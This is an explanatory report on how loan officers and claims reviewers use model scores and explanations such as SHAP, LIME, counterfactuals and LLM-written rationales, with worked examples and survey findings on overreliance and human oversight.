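# Human review and explainable AI in insurance claims and credit decisions

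## How a claim or loan application reaches a human reviewer

Insurers and lenders routinely decide whether to grant a loan, whether to pay a claim, and how much to pay. Many now run each case through a statistical model first. The model turns the data on file into a number, a rule turns the number into a recommendation, and a person often makes the final decision. This reviewer may be a loan officer, a claims handler, an underwriter (who decides whether and on what terms to insure someone) or a doctor on the insurer's staff. Next to the recommendation, the reviewer's screen may show an explanation of why the model produced it. The research field that works on such explanations is called explainable AI.

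Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Explainability* that a person who sees the reasons behind a credit score can judge whether they are plausible, and so can better decide when to follow the model and when to overrule it. That argument alone does not show how exactly an explanation helps, whether reviewers use explanations, or whether they decide better with them than with the score alone. A separate question is what an insurer or lender should do when the file holds too little information for either the model or the person to decide well.

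### A loan application

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for a €12,000 loan to buy a van. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) She enters her income, her rent, her debts and how long she has been trading. The bank adds her repayment record from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records from lenders. She still knows far more than the bank does about whether she can and will repay. Bauer and colleagues describe credit scoring as the lenders' response to that imbalance, because it summarizes observable facts in a single measure. Older scores used a few variables, such as income, employment history and past repayments. Newer models can also draw on transactions and other behavioral data.

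The model returns a risk score, here a 14% probability that the electrician will default. The bank sets thresholds for acting on this score based on how much it stands to earn or lose. Suppose it earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €9,000 on a default. At a default probability of p, the average profit per loan in euros is 1,000 × (1 − p) − 9,000 × p, which is positive only when p is below 10%. A cautious bank might let its system approve applications below 7%, recommend denial above 13%, and pass those in between to a person without a recommendation (a referral). At 14%, the system would recommend denying the electrician's application.

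A loan officer opens the file and sees the score, the recommendation and an explanation, perhaps a list with "short trading history" and "high card balances" at the top. The officer can accept the recommendation or change it. If the officer denies the loan, the bank sends the applicant a notice with the main reasons. In the US, these are usually reason codes, which are short standard phrases. The applicant can then correct a mistake in the data or ask the bank to reconsider, and EU consumer credit law gives applicants a right to human intervention if the bank assessed them automatically. The applicant can also try another lender, but then the first bank may never learn the outcome.

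### An insurance claim

A claim follows much the same route, but the data is messier. For example, a doctor may ask an insurer to pay for 14 more days in a rehabilitation clinic for a patient with a broken hip. This is a request for prior authorization, in effect a claim made before treatment instead of after it. The evidence arrives as letters, scans and invoices, and someone has to enter it into data fields.

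Insurers have begun using generative AI to extract data from documents such as invoices and medical reports. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers and found that nearly two-thirds use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses they reported were back-office tools, including tools for this kind of data extraction. If the software misses a line about a patient's second fall, the model will score the case without that detail, and a reviewer who reads only the summary won't see it either.

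Next, the model estimates a 35% chance that the request meets the insurer's criteria for a longer stay. The system automatically approves requests above 80% and sends the rest to a staff doctor, recommending denial for those under 50%. The doctor can approve the request, deny it or grant fewer days, since a recommendation on a claim can concern how much to grant as well as whether to approve it. The insurer notifies the patient and the clinic, and either may appeal.

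Real insurers also lean toward automating approvals and leaving denials to people. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covers 93 US health insurers surveyed by regulators in 16 states. Of the 76 that sell individual health plans, 52 were using AI, or planning or exploring its use, to approve prior authorization requests, but only 9 to deny them. Systems that automatically settle non-fraudulent claims were in use or under consideration at 29 insurers, and systems that flag suspicious claims for referral at 38. These counts combine systems in use with those only planned or being explored, so they show the direction of automation better than its present scale.

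### Which cases the reviewer sees

The industry calls the reviewer's role "human in the loop", a phrase that covers at least three different jobs. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026) call it a core principle among European insurers that use generative AI.

In some firms a reviewer decides every case, using the model's output only as advice. In others the system handles the clear cases, and a reviewer sees only those it refers or proposes to deny. In still others the system decides every case, and a person checks a sample afterwards or looks into a case when the customer complains.

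The stage at which a reviewer sees decisions limits which mistakes she can catch. Suppose a system approves 850 of 1,000 loan applications and recommends denying the other 150. A loan officer who sees only those 150 can approve a good borrower the system would have denied, but she cannot stop a bad loan among the 850, however skilled she is or however good the explanation. A reviewer who samples past decisions can spot a pattern and get someone to fix the rule, though this may come too late for the customer whose van or rehabilitation depended on the decision.

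The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's large banks, held workshops on AI with 13 of them in 2025. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks describe credit models as support for human decisions, except for small consumer loans, which some of them automate. Fraud models raise alerts in real time, and investigators follow them up. The ECB lists closer human oversight of larger loans and more complex products as an emerging practice. But it also found that banks disagree about what a human in the loop is. For some, that person only explains a credit decision to a customer who asks, so no human has to be involved in making it. These are the banks' own accounts, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalizing from such a small sample.

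The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of US state regulators, asked health insurers what share of their algorithms run without human intervention, what share suggest an answer to a person who decides, and what share supply information without suggesting anything. In the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 54 of 84 insurers said none of their algorithms run without human intervention, and another 21 said 5% do. Some 57 said they had algorithms that suggest an answer to a person.

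The 54 are weaker evidence for human decision-making than they seem, because they include 14 insurers that classified all their algorithms as "other", and some of the written comments on that category came from companies that do not use AI for decisions. One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether to count decisions or weigh their impact. The complaint is fair, because an insurer with one automated algorithm out of twenty would report 5%, even if that algorithm handled most of its claims.

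### How common the models are

Headline figures for AI adoption are high but show little about its use in lending or claims. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), a factsheet from the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. It lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no separate share for it.

ECB figures suggest that roughly one in seven large banks had AI credit scoring in production. Ten of the ECB's workshop banks used AI for credit scoring, and they made up about 67% of the large banks that had reported such systems in production. That implies around 15 banks in total, out of the 110 large banks that Singh and colleagues say reported for 2024. By the same calculation, about 38 banks, or one in three, had AI fraud detection in production.

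Far more loan officers than that probably work with a score. Singh and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether logistic regression, a long-established statistical technique that is standard in credit scoring, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. The label hardly matters to the reviewer, who has to decide whether to follow or overrule the score either way.

In the NAIC survey of US health insurers, 84% said they used AI. Responses were due by January 2025, so the figure is probably higher now. When Humphreys also counts insurers that are only planning or exploring AI, the share is 92% in health, compared with 88% in car, 70% in home and 58% in life insurance in earlier surveys. This ranking is uncertain because the health and life surveys counted some traditional statistical models as AI, while the car and home surveys did not. In Europe, EIOPA found in 2024 that 50% of non-life insurers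 and 24% of life insurers used AI in areas such as pricing, fraud detection and claims. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of financial firms used AI, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still cites that figure while a new survey is under way.

### Following and overruling the model

In this report, an explanation is anything on the reviewer's screen, other than the score and the recommendation, that is meant to show why the model produced them. For example, a score of 14% might appear with the explanation "Trading for less than two years: adds 5 points".

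An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. The loan officer overrides the model if she grants the electrician her loan, perhaps because she learns that the electrician's main client is the firm that used to employ her, a fact that no field on the form had room for. An override can be a rescue or a blunder, depending on whether the recommendation was right:

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
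|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer follows it** | Good decision | Overreliance |
| **The reviewer overrides it** | Underreliance | Good decision, if the new answer is right |

The staff doctor shows overreliance if he confirms the denial of the 14 days even though the second fall, described on page six of the hospital's letter, meets the insurer's criteria. A loan officer shows underreliance if she turns down an applicant with a sound score of 3% because she distrusts anyone who has changed jobs twice in a year. The "if" in the last cell matters mostly for claims, because a doctor who rejects a wrong figure of five days can still choose another wrong figure. When the only options are yes and no, overruling a wrong answer always gives the right one.

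Automation bias is a person's tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, often by not looking for evidence against it. A doctor has it if he reads the whole letter when the screen shows no recommendation but only the first page when it shows one. This bias produces overreliance, but overreliance can also happen without it, when a doctor reads everything and still agrees with a wrong recommendation. One insurer in the NAIC survey said that its monitoring can include timing decisions to detect possible automation bias. Timing is a crude measure because reviewers also decide easy cases quickly, and a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file and still defer to the model.

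### Why the right answer is hard to know

Overreliance and underreliance both presuppose that someone knows the right answer. Often nobody does.

A lender finds out whether a loan decision was right only months or years later, and only if it granted the loan. A bank can therefore use repayment records to check whether a loan officer was right to override a rejection, but not whether she was right to override an approval. The missing results also leave a gap in the data that lenders use to build their models.

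Even when a loan is granted, its outcome alone is weak evidence of whether the recommendation was right. Of 100 applicants with an accurate default score of 14%, 86 will repay. If the loan officer overrides the denial and the electrician repays in full, the recommendation was still right by the bank's arithmetic, because 100 such loans would earn €86,000 and lose €126,000. To show that her overrides add something, the bank would need a good number of them and would have to find that those borrowers default less than 10% of the time, its break-even point.

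Claim errors in the customer's favor are rarely discovered, because the customer has no reason to complain. Wrong denials are discovered mainly through appeals, and few people appeal. *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (Carroll, 2025), a presentation for the American Medical Association, cites figures from the health policy organization KFF on Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance program for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 96 were reversed on appeal and 883 were never appealed.

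The 81.7% may not hold for those 883 denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal can succeed on documents that the first reviewer never had. But the 883 weren't necessarily all correct either. In a survey that Carroll also cites, only 20% of physicians said they always appeal, and their reasons for not doing so included a lack of resources and the urgency of the care, which are unrelated to the merits of the claim. The figures also cover denials in general, whether or not a model was involved, so they don't measure how often reviewers wrongly follow a model. Measuring that for loans by checking decisions against repayment requires past applications with a known outcome, which means applications that some lender approved.

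## What reviewers are shown as an explanation

Next to the electrician's 14%, the loan officer's screen might show a bar chart, two standard phrases or a paragraph of prose. Separate software usually produces this explanation after the model has calculated the score. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* that the format need not depend on the kind of model behind the decision. A bank can therefore attach very different explanations to the same score, and what the loan officer learns depends on which one the bank picks.

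### How SHAP divides up a score

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the score. SHAP, the most widely used method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

In this invented example, a model estimates an applicant's probability of default from only two inputs, the share of her card limits she has borrowed and the length of her credit history. With no applicant data, the estimate is 8%. It is 14% with only her high card use, 10% with only her short credit history, and 21% with both. SHAP has to divide the rise of 13 percentage points, from 8% to 21%, between the two inputs.

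What each input adds depends on which one comes first, so SHAP takes the average over both orders:

| Order | Card use adds | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 14 − 8 = 6 | 21 − 14 = 7 |
| Short history first | 21 − 10 = 11 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| **Average** | **8.5** | **4.5** |

The loan officer would see "High card use: adds 8.5 points" and "Short credit history: adds 4.5 points", which sum to 13. She would not see that 5 of those points arise only when both inputs are present, perhaps because heavy borrowing is more worrying in someone with little track record. On its own, high card use adds 6 points and a short credit history adds 2, and SHAP splits the other 5 evenly between them.

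Real models have more inputs, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly. With 21 inputs, there are about 51 billion billion. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, but for others the software samples a few orders and estimates the rest. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) sampled four orders per applicant for a model with 21 inputs, which took about 440 runs of the model each time.

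The result also depends on which other applicants' values the software fills in when it scores an applicant "without" her card use. Someone has to choose those applicants, and the loan officer never sees the choice. Bauer and colleagues warn that different choices can divide the same score differently among the inputs, and that a lender could pick a group that makes a sensitive input look unimportant.

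### What the shares do not show

The 8.5 points describe the model's arithmetic. They don't mean card use causes default, since a lost job could lead to both. They don't even show which facts about the applicant mattered most. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a credit model on 32,581 loan applications, and a previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs by SHAP. Previous defaults did matter, but the loan grade, the second-ranked input, already reflected them. A loan officer who read the ranking literally would conclude that previous defaults barely affected the model's predictions.

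The bank also can't tell from the shares what would happen if the applicant paid off her cards. It would have to run the model again with the lower balance.

SHAP also takes the inputs as given. If the credit bureau has mixed up the applicant with someone who has maxed out three cards, the screen will still show 8.5 points for high card use. The explanation may help the loan officer spot the mistake by drawing her attention to that input, but it doesn't show that the input is wrong.

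Finally, the shares add up to the score even when the score is unreliable. If the model was trained on only a few self-employed electricians, its 14% may be little better than a guess, but SHAP will divide it up just as neatly as it would a score based on thousands of similar borrowers.

### LIME

LIME, another common feature attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, for example one with lower card use and another with a longer credit history. It runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. LIME presents the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

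LIME shows which inputs move the score for files similar to the applicant's, while SHAP explains the difference between her score and the average. LIME's coefficients need not add up to that difference, and its linear formula can miss combinations like the one above. Because the copies are random, running LIME twice on the same file can also give different lists. The extent of this problem seems to vary. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rated LIME the most stable of the methods it compared on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s that researchers often reuse.

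### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. The software alters the application, runs the model again, and keeps the smallest changes that lead to the desired result. Bauer and colleagues describe DiCE, a popular tool that returns several alternatives chosen to differ from each other. In their example, Bob has a credit score of 640, too low for a loan. He would have scored above 700 if he had earned 60,000 instead of 40,000, used 30% of his credit limit instead of 85%, or had fewer new accounts and a longer credit history.

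This tells the loan officer how far the case is from a threshold and which facts could move it across, but the officer also needs to know which threshold is meant. The electrician's bank approves applications below 7% and refers those from 7% to 13%, so a few more months of trading might get the electrician referred but would be far from enough to get her approved.

A counterfactual doesn't show how much each input contributed to the actual score. It may also propose something the applicant can't do, such as quickly lengthening their credit history. There are usually many valid counterfactuals, so someone has to choose which to show. Bauer and colleagues point out that a bank could show those that put the responsibility on the applicant and leave out one that reveals an illegal pattern in the model.

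### Similar past cases

The screen could also show earlier applicants who resemble this one. For models made up of many decision trees, one measure of similarity is the share of trees in which two applicants end up in the same final group. An advantage of this measure is that two applicants count as similar if the model treats them alike, even if they look different to a person. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) builds on this measure.

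In *Creation of User Friendly Datasets*, Chander and Srinivasan (2019) give the example of telling person A that she was denied because she resembled person B, who was also denied. They think this explanation could help an engineer check the model but would be of little use to the applicant. It would also be of little use to a loan officer, because B's denial may have been a mistake. Knowing whether similar borrowers repaid would be more useful, but the bank only knows that for the people it lent to.

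The choice of similar cases also can't reflect anything missing from the data. If the insurer's software did not extract the second fall from the hospital's letter, it will match the patient with the broken hip to people who fell once and went home on time.

### Rules from models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation software. In a traditional scorecard, each answer earns a fixed number of points, and the reviewer can see where an applicant lost them. In a small decision tree, the reviewer can follow the branches, for example "trading for less than two years" and then "card use above 60%", to a group of past borrowers and their default rate. In both cases the explanation is the model itself, so it can't misdescribe the calculation, though the calculation can still rest on wrong inputs or too few similar borrowers.

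But simple models make cruder distinctions between people. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a conventional scorecard assigns the same value to using 85% of a card's limit whether the borrower has a fifteen-year credit history with no missed payments or a two-year history with several recent ones.

Using a readable model can make the scores less accurate. On Pratama and Tseng's data, logistic regression ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 87% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did so 94% of the time. Pratama and Tseng describe the gap in earlier benchmark studies as material but not overwhelming, so a lender would have to measure it on its own loans before deciding that a readable model loses too much accuracy.

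### How a ranking becomes reason codes

Many US lenders draw the reason codes in a denial notice from a feature attribution. The software drops the inputs that lowered the applicant's risk, ranks the rest by how much they raised it, keeps the top few, and replaces each with a standard phrase. In the two-input example, 8.5 points for card use becomes "Balances too high compared with credit limits", and 4.5 points for short history becomes "Credit history too short".

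A reviewer who sees only the two phrases can't tell that card use counted for almost twice as much as credit history, or that a long record of steady income pulled the score in the other direction.

The ranking depends on whom the software compares the applicant with. The SHAP example used the average applicant, but a denied applicant may care more about how she differs from people who were approved. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a variant called Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing inputs from a single reference record.

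Sudjianto and Burakov compare denied applicants with those who only just passed, and show in a simulation that the choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a denial. One applicant had a recent serious missed payment and had used 53% of her available credit. The missed payment was her biggest disadvantage compared with a broad group of people who had narrowly passed, but her card use became the biggest when the group was narrowed to those with payment histories more like hers. Her record and the model were the same in both comparisons. US rules mention both applicants near the passing score and applicants in general as possible comparison groups, so a lender has some freedom to decide which reason comes first.

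The way a lender organizes its data can also change the list. Suppose a missed payment worth 6 points appears in the file under two labels. SHAP may give each label 3 points, and both could then rank below a 4-point reason that matters less. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid part of this problem by treating card balance, credit limit and card use as a single input, since any two determine the third.

### When methods disagree about the same case

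Even the two-input example has more than one reasonable answer. If the software adds each input to an empty file, card use gets 6 points and short history gets 2. If it removes each input from the complete file, they get 11 and 7. SHAP gives them 8.5 and 4.5. Card use ranks first under all three methods, but with twenty inputs the ranking can easily change from one method to another.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Sometimes the methods ranked different inputs as most important, and sometimes they disagreed about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. One data scientist described a loan denial for which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another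 counted it as a reason against the denial.

The researchers then compared how six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, explained each prediction. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit than on a criminal justice dataset with fewer inputs. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

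*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), a study from the neighboring field of fraud detection, compared the inputs that different explanation methods listed for the same transactions under review. On average, SHAP and LIME had 41% of their inputs in common, or between two and three of the six in each explanation. SHAP shared 53% with TreeInterpreter, a method designed for tree-based models, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%.

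Explanation methods appear to agree more when they rank inputs across a whole loan portfolio. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, although LIME's top input ranked eleventh in SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found six inputs in common on the German Credit dataset. But a loan officer decides one case at a time, and methods that agree on average across many applicants can still disagree about any one of them.

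Although explanation methods can disagree, the US research organization FinRegLab (2023) found that some tools can reliably identify the inputs that matter for various regulatory purposes, even in complex models. A lender still has to find out whether its own tool is one of them.

Faithfulness means how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Checking it is hard because the tests can disagree, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies. One test keeps only the inputs the explanation lists and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the score falls.

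Suppose again that a missed payment appears in the file twice, and the explanation lists only one of the entries. The explanation may pass the first test, because that entry is enough to produce the high score, but fail the second, because the other entry keeps the score high. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on the explanation's purpose. They apply this argument to a US bank's proposed method for choosing reasons for denial, and conclude that the purpose of the notice justifies some of the bank's choices but leaves others open.

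### Written rationales from language models

Few loan officers want to read a table of numbers, so some firms use language models to turn it into prose. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions are experimenting with such texts for relationship managers, call-center staff and compliance officers. Typically, the language model receives the applicant's data, the score and the largest SHAP values, and writes a short account of them.

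A language model performs very differently depending on whether it receives the SHAP ranking. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, using three language models and two credit models with 24 inputs each. When the language models only had to copy a ranking, they made one mistake in 3,000 attempts.

When they had to infer the four most important inputs from the applicant's data and score, they averaged between 6% and 23% correct, depending on the pairing. Three of the six pairings did worse than picking four inputs at random, which would get about 17% right. Two worked examples raised the range to between 18% and 52%. A rationale written without the attribution is therefore mostly a guess about what tends to matter in lending.

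Copying a list is much easier than writing about it, though. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the top three SHAP values for each of 100 denied applicants from German Credit and had them write an explanation. They then checked whether each text had the applicant's details right, whether it had the direction of each input right (raising or lowering the risk), and whether it put the inputs in the right order:

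| Language model | Details right | Direction right | Order right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The texts were for applicants, but a version for loan officers would start from the same table of SHAP values. Stronger models are now available and would probably do better. The results for the lowest-scoring models still matter, because a lender that needs a text for every application has a reason to use a small, cheap model.

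Across all the datasets in the study, 86% of the errors in direction presented something in the applicant's favor as a reason for the denial. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In German Credit, for example, the credit model often treated a "critical" credit history as a sign of lower risk. A loan officer who saw this odd result in a SHAP chart might well ask whether there was a problem with the model or the data. GPT-4o mini never described the result correctly. Its explanations made the result sound sensible, which removed the clue that could have led a reviewer to question the score.

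GPT-4o mini got the main reason right for 90% of men but only 65% of women. It tended to name the applicant's checking account whatever the SHAP values were, and the checking account was more often the main reason for men.

Pratama and Tseng describe a single case in which an applicant earning $92,000 a year wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. Their model put the default probability at 94%, and the size of the loan contributed by far the most to that estimate. The written rationale left out the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plans for the money, all of which had slightly lowered it. The rationale was written by phi-2, a small and old language model, and one case can't show how often this happens. It does show that careful instructions aren't enough, since the prompt contained the right numbers and included instructions to describe how they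 changed the risk.

A rationale can also add claims that the numbers don't support, even if it doesn't contradict them. In a sample dialogue in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a denied applicant is told that her income of $28,000 counted against her and that an income of around $50,000 might not. The first claim comes from a SHAP value. The second is a counterfactual, which SHAP values can't support, so someone would have to run the model with the higher income to test it.

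Software can easily catch many of these errors. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that the text mentions only inputs from the list, gives their directions correctly and includes the largest one. If the text fails, the system should show a standard template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that sends the text back for revision with a list of errors in value, direction and order. Such checks can make the prose match the SHAP table, but they don't test how well the table explains the model.

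Checking the reasons is harder when the language model also produces the score. AlMarri and colleagues had three small language models estimate the chance that borrowers would repay, and separately asked them whether each input helped or hurt that chance. The models' answers often matched the SHAP values computed from their own scores. But one model, Gemma 2 9B, classified a higher debt-to-income ratio as hurting the chance of repayment, even though its scores tended to be higher when the ratio was high. A loan officer reading that answer would have had no reason to doubt it. The researchers found the contradiction only by running the model hundreds of times for each borrower.

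## When an explanation should improve a reviewer's decision

An explanation helps only if it changes the reviewer's decisions for the better more often than for the worse. Even an accurate explanation of the model can fail to do this, and improving decisions gets harder as the model gets better.

### How good the overrides have to be

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether to pay a claim, and a share p of them are right. The reviewer overrides a share a of the right recommendations and a share b of the wrong ones. Her decision is right when she follows a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one, so the share of right decisions is:

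accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Without her it would be p. She adds (1 − p)b by correcting the model's errors and takes away pa by making new ones. Review therefore beats the model alone only if:

b/a > p/(1 − p)

In an invented example, an insurer's model is right on 85% of 2,000 claims, which makes 1,700 right recommendations and 300 wrong ones. That is about 5.7 right ones for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Here are three ways the review could go:

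| What the reviewer sees | Right ones overridden (a) | Wrong ones overridden (b) | b/a | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and recommendation only | 170 (10%) | 60 (20%) | 2 | 79.5% |
| Plus a persuasive explanation | 34 (2%) | 15 (5%) | 2.5 | 84.1% |
| Plus an explanation that helps her tell right from wrong | 85 (5%) | 150 (50%) | 10 | 88.3% |

In the first row the reviewer has some skill, since she is twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. But 170 of her 230 overrides are mistakes, and the insurer would get more claims right without her.

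The persuasive explanation makes her follow the model more often, whether or not it is right. Her accuracy rises by more than four points, so the explanation would appear successful in an experiment that only compared reviewers with and without explanations. But she now corrects 15 of the model's errors instead of 60, and she is still less accurate than the model alone. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) found hints of such an effect in a pilot study of loan decisions, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

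In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove that a reviewer who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones will never beat the model on average. She overrides both at the same rate. If the model is right on 85% of claims and she overrides 20% of its recommendations at random, her accuracy is 71%. If an explanation reduces her overrides to 5%, her accuracy rises to 81.5%, but she would do best by never overriding, which would match the model's 85%.

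People in experiments can be about as bad at deciding when to override a model as if they chose at random. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed a study by Liu and colleagues in which participants predicted whether people would reoffend, with help from a model that was right about 67% of the time. With one type of explanation, participants corrected 4.1 errors per 100 cases and introduced 10. They therefore overrode 15% of the model's correct predictions (a) and 13% of its wrong ones (b), which is slightly worse than overriding at random.

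A reviewer can also override so often that she does worse than the model, however skilled she is. If she overrides more than 600 of the 2,000 claims, she will make more than 300 new errors, even if she corrects all 300 of the model's. In small samples, she can beat the model by luck. If the model is right on seven of ten cases, a reviewer who overrides three at random will be more accurate than the model 18% of the time. An insurer that spot-checks ten files therefore learns very little about its reviewer.

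The formula gives every error the same weight, but a default costs the electrician's bank nine times what it earns on a repaid loan. A loan officer's decisions could therefore become more accurate and still reduce the bank's profit.

The outcome of a single loan is weak evidence of whether the recommendation was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore proposes calling it appropriate to follow the model whenever the model is likely to do better than the person, regardless of the outcome.

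### Explanations that let the reviewer check the answer

The reviewer can raise b without raising a only if she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps her do this only to the extent that it lets her check the recommendation, and that understanding how the model reached it isn't enough.

Their example is a program that solves mazes. If the program reports only that a maze has a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also highlights the path, she can check the answer in seconds by tracing it. A feature attribution doesn't allow this kind of check. A loan officer who reads "High card use: adds 8.5 points" learns how the model arrived at its score, but she can't work out from that whether the applicant will repay.

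Fok and Weld give two reasons why checking the model's reasoning for flaws seldom helps a loan officer. The model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it denies a sound applicant because of a short trading history. It can also be right for a bad reason, and an officer who spots the bad reason may then reject the right answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to decide the case from scratch.

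A comparison of 29 tasks from published experiments supports this. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people check the model's answer. In 21 of those 24, including lending and fraud detection, people working with the model did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when they saw only the model's recommendations and confidence scores. In all five tasks where the explanation let people check the answer, people working with the model did better than either alone.

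The split is clean, but it doesn't test the theory, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they did the sorting. All five successes also involved mazes or questions with a definite answer, so the kind of task may matter as much as the explanation.

If explanations help when reviewers can check them against evidence, they should help more with claims than with loans. Whether a patient with a broken hip meets the insurer's criteria depends largely on facts in the hospital's letter, so an explanation such as "second fall, page six" shows the insurer's doctor where to look. Whether an electrician will repay a loan depends on future events, so the loan officer can't check the forecast, though she can check inputs such as whether the card balances are really the applicant's.

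Even for claims, an explanation tends to make only one of the two possible answers easy to check. As Fok and Weld note, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a faulty path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, one sentence in the letter can show that the patient meets a criterion, but the doctor has to read the whole letter to confirm "no second fall found". Many reviewers mostly see denials, which often rest on missing evidence of this kind.

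The argument also makes faithfulness less important to the reviewer than it might seem. A pointer to page six helps the doctor even if the model never used page six. (A denial notice is another matter, since its purpose is to give the applicant the real reasons.)

### When checking is worth the effort

A reviewer who can check a recommendation may still accept it unchecked. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a choice rather than a fixed human weakness, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer.

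Suppose checking a claim takes six minutes and reveals half of the model's errors. If the model is right 85% of the time, the reviewer spends 80 minutes for each error she finds. An explanation that shortens the check to a minute and a half reduces this to 20 minutes. But if the model is right 95% of the time, finding each error with the six-minute check takes four hours, and she might understandably stop checking.

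Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones.

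An explanation written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, worked no better than no explanation. When the software instead colored the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a right answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

In these mazes, the AI's path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong and only then, so anyone who looked carefully was certain to find out whether it was right. Loan files offer no such check, and a SHAP chart doesn't add one. The experiments are good evidence that people will use a reliable check if it is easy and worthwhile, but they don't show that a clearer chart helps people when no reliable check exists.

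The bonus result may matter more to insurers than the results on design. Checking takes time that a claims handler needs to meet her daily quota, while most of the benefit goes to the patient. Since few people appeal, she may never learn which denials were wrong. On this theory, her workload and how her manager measures her work could affect overreliance as much as anything on the screen.

A firm can also make the reviewer put in the effort, for example by having her wait before she sees the model's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones. Both b and a went up, so decisions were no better overall.

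### What reviewers do with their own intuition

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people decide when to overrule a model by having 26 participants think aloud as they worked. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. The income task resembles a credit decision in that participants saw a table of facts and gave a yes-or-no answer.

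Participants overrode the model for three main reasons. Some had a strong view of their own. For example, one dismissed a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that hauling private goods pays well. Some disagreed with how much weight the model gave a particular fact. Others noticed a sign that the model was unreliable for that kind of case.

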